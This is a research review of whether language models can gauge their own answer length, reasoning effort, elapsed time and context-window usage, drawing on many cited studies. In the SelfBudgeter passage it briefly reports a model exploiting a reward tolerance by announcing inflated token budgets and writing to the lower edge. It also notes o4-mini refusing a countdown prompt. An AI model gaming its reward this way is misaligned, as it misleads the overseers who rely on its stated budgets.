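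Newer models still miss exact word counts, even very short ones. In *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models to answer 100 simple questions in exactly 5, 8, 10 or 12 words, three times each. Claude Opus 4.8 hit the exact number in 82.3% of attempts and GPT-5.5 in 62.7%. The researchers switched off GPT-5.5's reasoning, so it couldn't draft and count first. They set aside two Gemini models whose recorded answers were about three words long whatever the target, possibly because of a fault in collecting them. The other eleven models hit the exact number in 49.5% of attempts on average, and their answers were off by an average of 0.7 words. With a looser limit of 8 to 12 words, Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded every time, compared with 58.3% for exact numbers.

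The researchers then repeated the test with other wordings of the instruction, in which N is the target. The table gives the percentage of exact hits for five of the models.

| Model | "Answer using exactly N words" | "Avoid using any number of words other than N" | "Use no word count except N" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 80.7 | 78.3 | 24.0 |
| GPT-5.5, reasoning off | 63.7 | 42.7 | 32.3 |
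| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 56.3 | 40.0 | 41.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 53.7 | 4.0 | 7.7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 52.7 | 39.0 | 31.7 |

Counting eight words is equally hard under all three wordings, so counting ability alone can't explain these differences. In 90% of their judgements, five human readers took the two negative wordings to require exactly N words. A missed target is therefore poor evidence that a model miscounted, especially when the instruction is awkwardly worded. Zhan and colleagues ran most of these tests in June 2026, and neither benchmark includes Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4.

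### Putting the count into the text

Xiao and colleagues found that errors in estimating length and errors in controlling it tend to occur together. Llama 3.1 8B was much better at estimating words than tokens, and it also came closer to word targets, missing them by 33 words on average, compared with 109 tokens (roughly 80 words) for token targets. A comparison of three models can't establish that poor counting causes poor control, so the researchers supplied the missing count and tested whether control improved.

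The counter is software that pauses the model after each sentence and inserts a short marker with the number of tokens, words or sentences so far. The model then continues from the text, including the marker. The prompt explains the marker, and the model needs no further training. Harnesses that display an agent's token use rely on the same idea. The table gives the mean absolute error from the requested length without and with the counter.

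| Task | Model | Tokens | Words | Sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report summaries | Qwen3-4B | 58.2 → 61.3 | 70.7 → 32.0 | 15.9 → 1.4 |
| | Qwen3-8B | 52.0 → 22.8 | 60.6 → 21.2 | 3.8 → 0.6 |
| | Llama 3.1 8B | 108.7 → 33.9 | 32.8 → 16.2 | 2.9 → 0.3 |
| Biographies | Qwen3-4B | 80.5 → 93.4 | 27.7 → 19.4 | 10.9 → 0.3 |
| | Qwen3-8B | 78.9 → 22.8 | 55.1 → 9.2 | 2.7 → 0.1 |
| | Llama 3.1 8B | 97.6 → 36.9 | 51.7 → 22.0 | 4.9 → 0.8 |
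| Explanatory answers | Qwen3-8B | 59.8 → 61.0 | 46.1 → 20.9 | 1.8 → 0.1 |
| | Llama 3.1 8B | 70.0 → 24.5 | 39.6 → 15.6 | 3.5 → 0.1 |

The counter reduced the error in 21 of the 24 comparisons, often by more than half, so the lack of a usable count was evidently a large part of the problem. The three exceptions all involved token targets, two for Qwen3-4B (summaries and biographies) and one for Qwen3-8B (explanatory answers). Even in these cases, more answers came within 10 tokens of the target than before (37% instead of 9% for Qwen3-8B), so a minority must have missed by far more. Another model's quality score for Qwen3-8B's explanatory answers also fell, from 7.8 to 6.8. When the prompt included one worked example of using the counter, the three errors dropped to 26, 14 and 10 tokens, and Qwen3-8B's quality score returned to 7.8. These models apparently had trouble using the counter without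 an example.

*Prompt-Based One-Shot Exact Length-Controlled Generation with LLMs* (Xie and Lee, 2025) tests a prompt that makes the model count down as it writes. The prompt instructs the model to put a number before every word, starting at the requested length, and to stop at zero. Software then removes the numbers. To keep count, the model only has to subtract one from the last number it wrote. On requests for texts of 1 to 1,000 words, GPT-4.1 hit the exact length 94.2% of the time, compared with 1.9% when the prompt simply stated the length. Qwen3-8B, one of the models in the sentence-end experiment, went from 0.6% to 72.1%.

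The countdown also has drawbacks. The user pays for an extra marker with every word. On a set of varied instructions, the judged quality of GPT-4.1's answers fell by almost a point. It recovered when the model wrote a free draft first and then repeated it with the countdown, though only 66.9% of these answers had the exact length. OpenAI's o4-mini did worse on one measure, its average deviation, which rose from 4% to 48% of the requested length because the model sometimes refused or stopped after the first few markers. Xie and Lee suspect that the model treated the countdown as a request to reveal its hidden reasoning.

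The sentence-end counter gives an accurate count and leaves most of the writing undisturbed, but it requires control of the software that runs the model. The countdown works in any chat window, but the model can make mistakes in it. Neither method gives the model self-knowledge in the sense used earlier, because any reader could find the count in the text.

Another approach is to train the model to count. In *LARFT*, Zhang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained four open models with 3 to 8 billion weights to state the number of words in texts the models had written. This training alone hardly changed how well the models kept to a requested length. Qwen2.5-3B's *LIFEBench* score rose from 46.0 to 46.8, and Llama 3.2 3B's fell from 40.9 to 40.7. But when the researchers followed it with reinforcement learning that rewarded models for coming close to the requested length, scores averaged 3.9 points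 higher than with reinforcement learning alone. Doing both kinds of training at the same time added another 3.0 points. Measuring and controlling length are thus separate skills, although practice at the first can make training for the second more effective.

### Asking for a forecast

Companies that run models would like to predict answer lengths so that they can batch requests whose answers will be similar in length. A server pads the shorter answers in a batch to match the longest, which wastes computing time. *Response Length Perception and Sequence Scheduling* (2023) tried the simplest method, asking the model in the prompt to estimate its response length before answering. It reported that models trained to follow instructions had an overall sense of the response they were about to write, though some small ones failed to produce the response at all.

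A forecast in this format can be self-fulfilling. Once the model has written that its answer will take 200 tokens, that number is part of its context, and the model may write to that length as it would to a length given in the request. This is not a problem for scheduling, but it makes an accurate forecast poor evidence of self-knowledge.

*Emergent Response Planning in LLMs* (2025) avoids this problem by comparing each forecast with an answer the model wrote in a separate run. Base models, which are not trained to follow instructions, received a few example answers with their lengths. Their forecasts still had a rank correlation near zero with the true lengths, so they gave almost no indication of which answers would be longer. Fine-tuned models' forecasts were only slightly better. Probes on the models' activations predicted the lengths much more accurately than either set of forecasts,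 and the paper concludes that models encode more about a coming answer than they can report.

### Reading length from the activations

A linear probe takes the model's activations at a given token, a list of thousands of numbers, multiplies each by a fixed weight, and adds the products and a constant. With activations h₁ to hₙ, weights w₁ to wₙ and constant b, the estimate is w₁h₁ + … + wₙhₙ + b. If there were only two activations, 0.5 and 2, with weights of 100 and 30 and a constant of 10, the estimate would be 50 + 60 + 10 = 120 tokens.

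To find the weights, researchers run the model on many prompts and record the activations along with the number of tokens that followed. They adjust the weights to minimize the squared errors, without changing the model. A weighted sum can do very little computing itself, so if it predicts well on new prompts, the activations must already contain the information in a simple form.

Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026), in *How Much is Left?*, trained two such probes on each of three open models, Llama 3.1 8B, Olmo 3 7B and Mistral 7B. One probe predicts the total length of the answer from the activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model has written anything. The other predicts how many tokens remain at each point in the answer. The baseline always predicts the median of the test data, which is the best possible constant guess. On five natural-language datasets, the first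 probe's error was between 0.57 and 0.88 times the baseline's, so its predictions were better than a constant guess but still rough.

Part of the remaining error is unavoidable, because answers to the same prompt vary in length. When the researchers ran Llama ten times on each problem in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the length of a run differed from the median of the other nine by 34.8 tokens on average. No prediction from the prompt alone could do much better. The constant guess missed by 58.7 tokens and the probe by 42.3, so the probe achieved 69% of the possible improvement.

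Comparing the second probe with a simple countdown shows whether the activations contain new information once the model has started answering. The countdown takes the estimate from the end of the prompt and subtracts one for each token written. On the same problems, it missed the remaining length by 44.0 tokens on average, and the second probe missed by 36.6. The probe was more accurate by more than one token in 13 of 20 combinations of model and dataset. So in most cases, the activations contain an updated estimate of the remaining length.

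One such update occurs when a model goes back on something it has written. In Qwen3-4B's answers to the same problems, the word "Wait" appeared 55 times, usually at such a reversal. At that word, the probe's estimate of the remaining length rose by 72.8 tokens on average, while at comparable points elsewhere it fell by 0.7. The rise could mean that the model has registered that more work remains, but the probe may simply have learned that long passages tend to follow "Wait". Merzouk and colleagues note that their comparison can't rule out this second explanation. The estimates were also poor in these answers. In one, the estimate rose from 71 to 277 tokens when about 800 remained.

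The researchers also tested whether the probe's weights, which define a direction in each layer's activations, could be used to change the length of Llama's answers. They added or subtracted a multiple of one layer's direction at every token. At layer 24, answers averaged 155 tokens with the strongest subtraction in the chosen range, 227 with no change, and 283 with the strongest addition. Results at other layers were erratic. A moderate addition at layer 16 made 67% of answers reach the 1,024-token limit, while the same addition at layer 8 shortened them. The researchers chose layer 24 after seeing these results and did not try a random direction for comparison. The experiment therefore shows that changing activations in this way can change answer length, but not that this direction normally determines when the model stops.

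Probes trained on one natural-language dataset beat the constant guess on other datasets in 29 of 44 cases, so what they learn generalizes only partly. The researchers also excluded every answer that reached the 1,024-token limit, which removed about a third of Llama's answers on the dataset with the longest reasoning. The results therefore can't show whether a model's activations predict that an answer will exceed the limit.

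Probes can also recover how much a model has already written. *Length Representations in Large Language Models* (2025) looks for this count in the activations of models writing summaries. In *LARFT*, probes at the last token of an answer could recover its length from the second layer onwards, but probes at the first token, before the rest was written, could predict the length only from about the tenth layer. It is unsurprising that the length so far can be recovered earlier, because a model receives the order of its tokens as part of its input, while a forecast takes more processing.

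### Predictors built for scheduling

Engineers have built more complicated predictors for use on servers. *When Will the Tokens End?* (Piotrowski, Bystroński and colleagues, 2025) uses a small neural network to predict the remaining tokens from the activations of several layers of Llama 3 8B. The network more than halved the relative error on short answers. *Length Value Model* (2026) predicts length from the end of the prompt and measures its accuracy against 64 sampled answers per prompt, so that one unusually long answer doesn't count as a failed prediction. Its accuracy improved with model size.

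Xie, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Output Length via Entropy-Guided Representations*, predict length by combining the model's activations from the whole prompt. They give more weight to tokens where the model's next-token prediction was uncertain, because these proved more informative about length. On a new benchmark with long texts, reasoning and repeated sampling, their average error was 111 tokens, compared with 146 for the best earlier predictor tested. The earlier methods included the 2023 approach of asking the model. A second version revises its prediction at every token, for prompts that yield answers of very different lengths.

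The method also predicted the answer lengths of GPT-4 and Claude 2 better than competing methods. Outsiders can't access those two models' activations, so the method must have used activations from a different model that processed the same prompts. Such a predictor can evidently work without information from inside the model whose answer length it predicts.

Some models' outputs show early in generation roughly how long the answer will be. A diffusion language model fills in all positions of its answer at once and refines them over several steps, instead of writing one token after another. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) gives the example of a request to explain photosynthesis in two sentences. After the first step, the model gave every position beyond the 55th a probability of almost 1 of being empty, although the words were not yet fixed. The final answer had 50 tokens. The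 expected length is the sum of 1 − pᵢ over all positions, where pᵢ is the probability that position i is empty. This sum predicted the final length well, and it requires no trained probe because the probabilities are part of the model's ordinary output.

### Whether the model knows its length

Much of what a probe picks up may be information about the prompt, so the probe results don't establish that a model knows how long its answer will be but fails to say so. On the school mathematics problems, Merzouk and colleagues also tested a simple predictor that used only the prompt's length and words. Its error was 50.5 tokens, which gave it half of the probe's improvement over the constant guess. At least that half is therefore available to anyone who can read the question, and a better outside predictor might find more. The rest could be information that only the model has, but nobody has shown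 that it is.

The comparison between probes and models' stated forecasts is also uneven. For the mathematics problems, the researchers trained the probe on about 7,500 prompts, each paired with the true number of tokens in the answer, whereas a model asked for a forecast gets no such training. Its activations might distinguish long answers from short ones even if it hasn't learned to convert that difference into a number. Better training might close the gap, though Binder and colleagues' models still failed to predict their response length after training on their own behaviour.

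Information can also be present in the activations without affecting the model's answers, as in the quantized models that could not report their own precision. Steering makes it more plausible that the length direction matters for writing, but writing and reporting may depend on different parts of the model. A model could stop at the right place because each sentence makes a certain continuation likely, and still have no estimate of the total length to report when a user asks.

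A researcher could test whether a forecast uses this information by steering the model along the length direction before it answers "How many tokens will your answer take?" The prompt stays the same, so an outside reader's forecast would not change. If the model's forecast rises by about as much as its actual answers lengthen, the forecast probably depends on the same activations as the writing. Merzouk and colleagues measured the length of the steered answers but did not ask for forecasts.

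Such a test needs controls, because steering might make the model give larger numbers in general. The researcher should also ask the steered model for the length of another model's answer, or for an unrelated quantity such as the height of a building, and these numbers should stay the same. Steering with random directions of equal strength should affect the forecast much less. The reverse test is to remove the length direction from the activations while the model makes its forecast. If the forecast uses that direction, it should become less accurate, while answers to unrelated questions should not get worse.

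These tests would show that the report depends on an internal state, but not that it is worth asking for. For that, the model's forecasts must also beat those of a second model trained on the same past answers. The comparison must then be repeated with the models' roles reversed, as in Binder and colleagues' experiment. Estimates made partway through an answer can be tested in a similar way. A researcher could stop an answer halfway, show the second model the same half, and ask both models how much remains. To keep the comparison fair, the first model would finish the answer in a separate run, with neither the question about length nor its estimate in context.

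## Reasoning effort and elapsed time

The length of an answer is a poor guide to how hard a reasoning model worked or how long it took, because most of the model's text comes before the answer. *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) reports that reasoning accounted for a median of 94.7% of inference cost across runs with reasoning switched on. Questions about effort and time can confuse the effort setting, the reasoning tokens spent, the elapsed time and the problem's difficulty, which depends on who is solving it.

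A call takes roughly w + (r + a)/v seconds, where w is the wait before the first token, r and a are the numbers of reasoning and answer tokens, and v is the speed in tokens per second. If the wait is 2 seconds, a call with 3,000 reasoning tokens and a 300-token answer takes 57 seconds at 60 tokens per second and 24 seconds at 150. Garikaparthi points out that some providers now offer a single model at several speeds.

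### What the effort setting controls

Anthropic's *Effort* describes the effort setting as "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget", so "high" does not stand for a fixed amount of reasoning. At a low level, Claude still reasons about hard problems, but less than at a higher one. The setting also affects tool calls, but it barely changes the length of replies on Claude Fable 5.2. Developers who need a strict limit set a separate maximum number of output tokens.

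Anthropic's *What does Claude's effort setting control* adds that the model still adjusts how much work it does to suit the problem, and that the setting raises or lowers this baseline. One effort level therefore covers a wide range of token counts. Anthropic's *Steering thinking* says that Claude may skip reasoning entirely on simple queries at medium effort, so an answer produced at that level may have used no reasoning tokens.

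Level names also mean different things on different models. Claude Sonnet 5.5 reasons a different amount at a given level than Sonnet 5 did, because Anthropic recalibrated the levels. Claude Opus 5.5 defaults to medium, while earlier Opus models default to high, so a program that doesn't set the effort level runs one level lower after the upgrade. *Can LLMs in Draft-Verify-Revise Pipelines Resolve Deictic Ambiguity?* (2026) compares several models on the same task. Average reasoning never fell as the setting rose, but it peaked at 1,076 tokens for Claude Opus 4.6 at "max" and at 7,611 for GPT-5.2 at "xhigh".

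Sometimes the setting makes little difference even within one model. Hu and Wang (*Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, 2026) gave six kinds of reasoning problem to GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B, two open models from OpenAI, at low, medium and high effort. On arithmetic, the models wrote about as many reasoning tokens at high effort as at low. The gap was larger on some logic and relational problems, but still small compared with the roughly tenfold differences between kinds of problem. Hu and Wang conclude that the setting acts as an upper limit on reasoning, and that training determines how much the model does on each problem.

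The arithmetic result is weak evidence for a general rule, because easy sums need little reasoning at any setting. Gemini 3.8 Flash behaved very differently in *Playing log(N)-Questions over Wikipedia Abstracts* (2026), which tests models with a guessing game. At high effort, it used 30,000 to 61,000 reasoning tokens on a single call and sometimes had too little of its 64,000-token output limit left to finish the answer. At medium effort, it outperformed two other models at high effort.

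More effort doesn't guarantee a better result. In *CLASHarness* (2026), a benchmark for computer-using agents, moving from low to high effort improved five of ten models and left four unchanged. The tenth, Gemini 3.5 Flash, fell from 13.5% of tasks passed to 3.0% because it kept repeating its reasoning until it reached the 20-step limit.

### Reasoning tokens and difficulty

Within one model, reasoning tokens tend to rise with difficulty. Hu and Wang compared token counts with the time people took on the same problems. The correlation between the logarithms of the two ranged from 0.24 to 0.91, depending on the model, the kind of problem and the effort setting. Models used more tokens on harder arithmetic, such as adding three numbers instead of two, in 47 of 48 comparisons. De Varda and colleagues had found the same general pattern in DeepSeek-R1 in 2025, with an average correlation of 0.57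 within each kind of task.

Arthur (2026), in *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, tested problems whose difficulty is hard to guess from their form. In each of 160 items, people and models chose the more plausible of two explanations for an everyday situation. Arthur first removed the effect of item length, since longer items take longer to read. The remaining correlations between human response times and model token counts ran from 0.23 for Qwen3-32B to 0.55 for GPT-OSS-120B, so response times accounted for between 5% and 30% of the variation in tokens. DeepSeek V3, which is not a reasoning model, reached 0.20 when asked to think step by step, and the difference between its correlation and DeepSeek-R1's was not statistically significant.

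On the hardest problems, models can reason less as difficulty increases. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, gave reasoning models puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver moves a stack of disks between three pegs, and made them harder by adding pieces. The models used more reasoning tokens as the puzzles grew until accuracy was close to collapse, then used fewer, although they had plenty left. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) reports a similar decline in some 2026 models. On failed attempts, Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 101,700 output tokens at the easiest of four difficulty levels and 73,900 at the hardest, while DeepSeek V4 Pro averaged 79,100 and 54,800. According to the paper, the simplest explanation is that the models abandon each line of reasoning sooner. Kimi K2.6, however,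 used slightly more tokens at the hardest level than at the easiest, counting all its attempts.

A model that judges from the problem that it must have thought hard would be wrong when it gave up early. Comparisons between models are also unreliable. In *CLASHarness*, the models that reasoned more per round tended to pass fewer tasks (a rank correlation of −0.70).

Researchers also disagree about whether tokens measure effort. *Performative Thinking?* (2025) found only a loose link between trace length and problem complexity in small models trained from scratch on search problems. *Think Deep, Not Just Long* (2026) instead proposes an internal measure, the share of tokens for which the model's prediction keeps changing until the deeper layers. There is therefore no agreed way to check a model's answer to "How hard did you think?", although the number of reasoning tokens it reports can be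 checked against the log.

### How well the log records reasoning

Logged counts of reasoning tokens can be imprecise or missing. OpenAI's o3 reported reasoning tokens in blocks of 64, according to *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025), so an estimate that differs from the log by 30 tokens could be exactly right. Some providers gave no count. Partly for this reason, *Reasoning about Reasoning* (February 2026) had to leave Claude models out of an experiment and use GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

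A log entry of zero reasoning tokens is also ambiguous. *AI4Fire* (2026), which tests models on wildfire tasks, sent requests through an intermediary service without specifying an effort level. The logs show zero reasoning tokens for Claude models and medians between 0 and 55 for GPT-6 Astra. The paper warns that a reported zero does not establish that reasoning was off, because the service may have dropped or translated settings.

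Users can't tell how much a model reasoned by counting the reasoning text they see. Anthropic's *Thinking* explains that a different model writes the summary shown to the user, and that newer Claude models return no reasoning text by default. The model that did the reasoning never receives the summary. A 100-word summary is therefore consistent with a model's report that it used 4,000 reasoning tokens.

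### Asking a model how much it reasoned

No published experiment appears to have tested whether models can name their effort setting or state how many reasoning tokens they used. Any claim that they can or cannot do this therefore rests on related evidence.

The effort setting and the reasoning token count would need different tests. Anthropic's software writes the effort level into Claude's prompt, unlike the sampling temperature, which the network never receives. A Claude model that names its effort level correctly may have read it there, so testing whether it can tell the level in any other way would require hiding or falsifying that part of the prompt. The number of reasoning tokens is normally not in the prompt, so the model would have to estimate it from the reasoning still in its context or from some internal tally.

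*Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025) trains a separate model to estimate the number of hidden reasoning tokens from the problem, the answer and the length of each, so that customers can check what a provider bills. A model's report of its own token count would have to be more accurate than such an outside estimate to show self-knowledge. Models may have internal information to base a report on, since *On Reasoning Strength Planning in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) used a probe to predict the count from Qwen models' activations on the question alone, but the cautions about length probes apply here too.

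### When the reasoning is no longer in the context

The timing of the question matters because some harnesses remove old reasoning. Anthropic's documentation illustrates this with a request for the weather in Paris. The model reasons, calls a weather tool and receives the result. Its first stretch of reasoning stays in its context because the tool call and the final answer belong to one turn. The model then reasons again and answers. On older Claude models, the software strips both stretches of reasoning when the user sends the next message, leaving only the request, the tool call, the result and the answer.

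If a model's reasoning is removed from its context before the user asks "How much did you think about that?", an answer such as "only briefly" can only describe how the remaining text looks. In October 2025, Anthropic's *Understanding the context window* described this removal as automatic.

Current models mostly keep their earlier reasoning, as described at the start, and Claude Haiku 5.5 has now joined them, while Haiku models up to 4.5 still lose theirs. But there are exceptions even for the newest models. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* lists several:

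- The user or a routing program switches models. Claude Opus 5.5 can't read the reasoning of Claude Fable 5.1, so the software leaves it out and Opus 5.5 answers without it. If the conversation returns to Fable 5.1, the reasoning returns too.
- One model refuses a request and another takes over. None of the permitted replacements can read the first model's reasoning.
- The conversation moves to another account. Reasoning from Claude Fable 5.2, Sonnet 5.5 and some others works only in the original account or a linked one.
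- The harness changes an earlier message. Depending on a setting, the request then fails or proceeds without the reasoning that followed the change.

When the software drops reasoning in one of these ways, a field in its response lists the dropped blocks. The harness can use this field to detect that reasoning is missing, but the field isn't included in the model's prompt. A researcher who tests recall needs to record it along with the token count. Otherwise, the experiment could mix answers from models that still had their reasoning with answers from models that had to guess.

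### Setting a token budget before solving

A model can also state a token budget in advance and then try to keep to it. Han, Wang and colleagues (2024) did this with prompts alone in *Token-Budget-Aware LLM Reasoning*. They first asked the model for the minimum number of tokens a question required, then told it to reason step by step in fewer tokens than that. With GPT-4o-mini, average output across six sets of mathematics questions fell from 461 to 149 tokens, while accuracy fell from 83.8% to 81.0%.

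The model did not treat the token budget as a strict limit. On one problem, it wrote 258 tokens with no budget, 86 with a budget of 50, and 157 with a budget of 10. Apparently, an impossibly small budget shortens the output less than a tight one does.

In *SelfBudgeter*, Li, Dong and colleagues (2025) trained models to set the budget themselves. The output has two labelled parts, first the budget as a whole number and then the full solution, including the reasoning. If the user sets a limit, the software fills in the number and the model writes only the solution.

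The model first learned the format from 3,630 solved mathematics problems, each with its solution's true length in the budget field. Reinforcement learning then scored its attempts on about 30,000 more problems, based on whether the answer was correct, whether the budget was larger than the original model had needed, and how close the solution's length came to the budget.

For a budget b, a solution of length ℓ and a tolerance α, a solution within αb of the budget scores

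s_min + (s_max − s_min) × ½[1 + cos(π|ℓ − b*|/(2αb))].

Here b* is the most rewarded length, (1 − α)b for a correct answer and (1 + α)b for a wrong one. Correct answers thus earn more for being short, and wrong ones for continuing to work. Outside the tolerance, the score is s_min. Correct answers range from 0.5 to 1 and wrong ones from −0.5 to 0. With a budget of 1,000 tokens and a tolerance of 0.2, the scores are:

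| Length of solution | Correct answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 700 | 0.50 | −0.50 |
| 800 | 1.00 | −0.50 |
| 1,000 | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| 1,200 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| 1,300 | 0.50 | −0.50 |

The model loses another 0.4 if its budget exceeds the length of the original model's correct solution. A correct answer still scores at least 0.1, more than any wrong one, so the model can't gain by giving up accuracy to meet its budget. But when the tolerance stayed wide, the model learned to exploit it by announcing inflated budgets and then writing close to the lower edge of the permitted range. Li and colleagues therefore narrowed the tolerance steadily during training.

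The next table compares the resulting models with the originals, two small versions of DeepSeek-R1. It gives accuracy and average output length in tokens on school math problems (GSM8K), harder problems (MATH500) and competition problems (AIME 2025).

| Model | GSM8K | MATH500 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 1.5 billion weights | 73.1%, 2,865 | 74.9%, 5,327 | 22.2%, 14,444 |
| SelfBudgeter, 1.5 billion | 84.1%, 1,232 | 78.5%, 2,327 | 21.1%, 4,288 |
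| Original, 7 billion weights | 87.1%, 1,918 | 86.7%, 5,387 | 28.9%, 22,159 |
| SelfBudgeter, 7 billion | 90.3%, 991 | 86.9%, 2,667 | 30.0%, 12,242 |

The savings are large, and accuracy held up or improved almost everywhere. Much of the saving came from cutting filler. Li and colleagues examined 381 GSM8K problems that both the original model and the smaller SelfBudgeter solved, but where SelfBudgeter's solution was much shorter. In these, 96% of the reductions came from removing phrases such as "Let me check".

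It is less clear how well the models kept to their budgets, because the best figures come from a different version. In that version, 97.7% of solutions on GSM8K and 95.8% on the MATH problems came within 50% of the budget, up from 85.8% and 41.2% after the first stage of training. But it solved only 76.3% of the GSM8K problems and 63.5% of the MATH problems, and versions with better starting data met the 50% margin in only 71% to 80% of cases. The margin is also generous, since any length from 500 to 1,500 tokens satisfies a budget of 1,000.

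A close match doesn't show that the model foresaw how much reasoning the problem would take. Like the length forecasts described earlier, the budget can be self-fulfilling, and here training rewards the model for staying near it. When Li and colleagues filled in their own budgets, larger budgets led to longer solutions. The model's budgets do contain some information about the problems, because they increased steadily with difficulty. Users can also get a rough idea of the wait from them, whether or not the model foresaw the length.

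### Forecasting seconds

A model can influence how many tokens it uses, but not how fast its hardware runs. In Garikaparthi's experiment, models forecast how many seconds they would take on each of 68 tasks before starting it. The tasks ranged from writing "hello world" to building a regular-expression engine, and included debugging, summaries, stories and logic puzzles. The ratio in the table is the forecast divided by the actual time.

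| Model | Median ratio | Correlation with true time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 6.11 | 0.55 |
| GPT-4o | 3.60 | 0.35 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.78 | 0.18 |
| OLMo3-7B | 0.55 | −0.06 |

The two OpenAI models typically forecast tens of seconds or minutes for tasks that took a few seconds. Garikaparthi attributes this to training text, which describes how long people take to do such work. The correlations for the two small open models, given as 0.03 and −0.13 in the paper's appendix, were not significant. OLMo3-7B's forecasts were 15% too long on trivial tasks and 61% too short on very hard ones, so they rose much less than the true times as tasks got harder.

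Garikaparthi timed the OpenAI models from sending the request to receiving the full response, so the measured times include network and server delays. These delays don't explain the overestimates, because excluding them would shorten the measured times and make the ratios of estimated to actual time even higher.

GPT-5's median ratio of forecast to actual time was 7.78 at minimal reasoning effort, 8.87 at low, 6.05 at medium and 3.78 at high. The ratio fell at high effort largely because the work took longer, which brought the actual times closer to the forecasts, which were on the scale of human working times. The smaller error is therefore weak evidence that more reasoning made the model better at judging time.

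Turning on Qwen3-8B's reasoning mode raised the correlation from 0.03 to 0.44 but lowered the median ratio from 0.78 to 0.59. The model's forecasts probably lengthened, but not enough to match the longer output. Reasoning multiplied the output by three to five, so unchanged forecasts should have lowered the ratio to about 0.2. Garikaparthi's conclusion that the model ignores the time its reasoning takes therefore seems too strong.

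Feedback might correct a consistent bias. In a small trial, Garikaparthi told GPT-5 how far off its estimate was on one task, and its average overestimate fell from 13.2 times on the first five tasks to 2.3 times on five new ones. The new tasks may have been easier to forecast, and individual estimates were still off by a factor of two to four.

### Which of two tasks takes longer

The 26 difficult pairs test whether a model can at least rank its own durations, and the four models scored between 46% and 58% on them. Five pairs have almost identical times, such as 5.63 and 5.69 seconds, which nobody could order reliably. Ten match different kinds of task that took similar times. In the other eleven, the task with the harder label finished first, as when a "hard" programming task took 9.4 seconds and a "medium" logic puzzle took 10.1.

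GPT-5 got only 2 of those eleven right. A model guessing at random would do that badly 3.3% of the time, so Garikaparthi infers that GPT-5 relied on apparent difficulty. The inference is plausible, but the evidence is thin. The other three models scored 45% to 55% on the same pairs, and if all four had guessed, the chance that at least one got 2 or fewer right would be about 12%. Some of the time differences are also tiny, and in one pair the harder task finished first in most runs but took slightly longer on average.

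### Recalling seconds and timing agents

The models were no better at recalling how long a response had taken. GPT-4o's estimates averaged 42 seconds for tasks that took 8, and GPT-5's averaged 32 seconds for tasks that took 19. OLMo3-7B's averaged 30 seconds for tasks that took 27, but this was probably luck, since its estimates didn't correlate with the actual times across tasks. The recall prompt included the task and the response but not the reasoning, so GPT-5 had to estimate its time without seeing much of what it had spent that time on. Nobody has repeated the test on a newer model that keeps its reasoning.

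Garikaparthi also gave six longer jobs, such as building a web page and repairing a program with several files, to agents that could run commands and edit text. GPT-5 completed each job in 41 to 75 seconds. Its estimates before each job were 5.9 to 26 times too long, and its estimates afterward ranged from less than half to 28 times the true time.

GPT-4o's results are harder to interpret. It finished two jobs in 8 and 12 seconds, after forecasting 11 and 15 times as long. The other four ran for 609 to 616 seconds. Times this close together suggest that the harness stopped the agent at a ten-minute limit, so the work itself may have needed longer. GPT-4o's forecasts for these four jobs were within a factor of about two and a half, but afterward it estimated that each had taken no more than about half a minute. Garikaparthi's summary that agents' forecasts were 5 to 10 times off fits most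 of the GPT-5 jobs and none of GPT-4o's. With six jobs and two older models, the experiment can show that large errors happen, but not how common they are in current agents.

### Time that passes between actions

An agent can also make mistakes by ignoring time that passes while it is idle. Suppose an agent checks that a train is on schedule, and the user replies three hours later, "Good, should I leave now?" If the harness adds no timestamps, the context looks the same as if the user had replied after three seconds. The agent may then repeat the old result when it should check again.

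Garikaparthi cites *Your LLM Agents Are Temporally Blind* (Cheng and colleagues, 2026), which examines whether agents account for elapsed time when deciding whether to use a tool, and describes a misalignment with human perception of time. This failure is different from badly forecasting how many seconds a task will take. The agent in the train example needs to know that enough time has passed for its information to go out of date, but it doesn't need to know its own speed. A timestamp on each message would show how much time has passed, but the agent must still recognize that a three-hour gap means it should check again.

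## How full the context window is

The text in a model's context window doesn't show how full the window is unless the harness adds a figure. But an agent on a long job still has to decide when to save its notes, which old material to discard and whether it has room to open another large file.

### Used, remaining and usable length

The tokens remaining are the window size minus the tokens already in the context. Claude Fable 5.2 has a window of 1 million tokens, so with 400,000 used, 600,000 remain. It can't write them all in one answer, because Anthropic limits the output of a single request to 128,000 tokens. The harness may also replace the history with a summary before the window is full. In *Context Language Models*, a harness modelled on Codex does this at 75% of the token limit, so an agent with a limit of 32,000 tokens can use about 24,000 before its history is summarized.

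Performance can start to fall long before the window is full. Anthropic uses the term "context rot" for the loss of accuracy and recall as the token count grows. The length at which the decline begins varies with the model and the task, so usage logs don't record it. In *LLM Agents Are Latent Context Managers*, a simple agent running Gemini 3 Flash attempted 75 tasks, such as sorting email and filling in spreadsheets, in versions that produced more and more text. It solved 84% of them at the 8,000-token setting, 52% at 64,000 and 12% at 256,000. Part of this drop came from the harness cutting older text when the context reached its limit, so the figures don't isolate the effect of length.

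A model could therefore report correctly that its window is 20% full and already be past the length at which it works well.

### Why the prompt doesn't give the answer

A prompt normally doesn't include its own token count or the size of the context window, so a model may have to estimate the window size from its training text, which describes earlier models. Suppose a model's estimate is 200,000 tokens but its actual window is 1 million. At 180,000 tokens, it will estimate that the window is nearly full, when 820,000 tokens remain.

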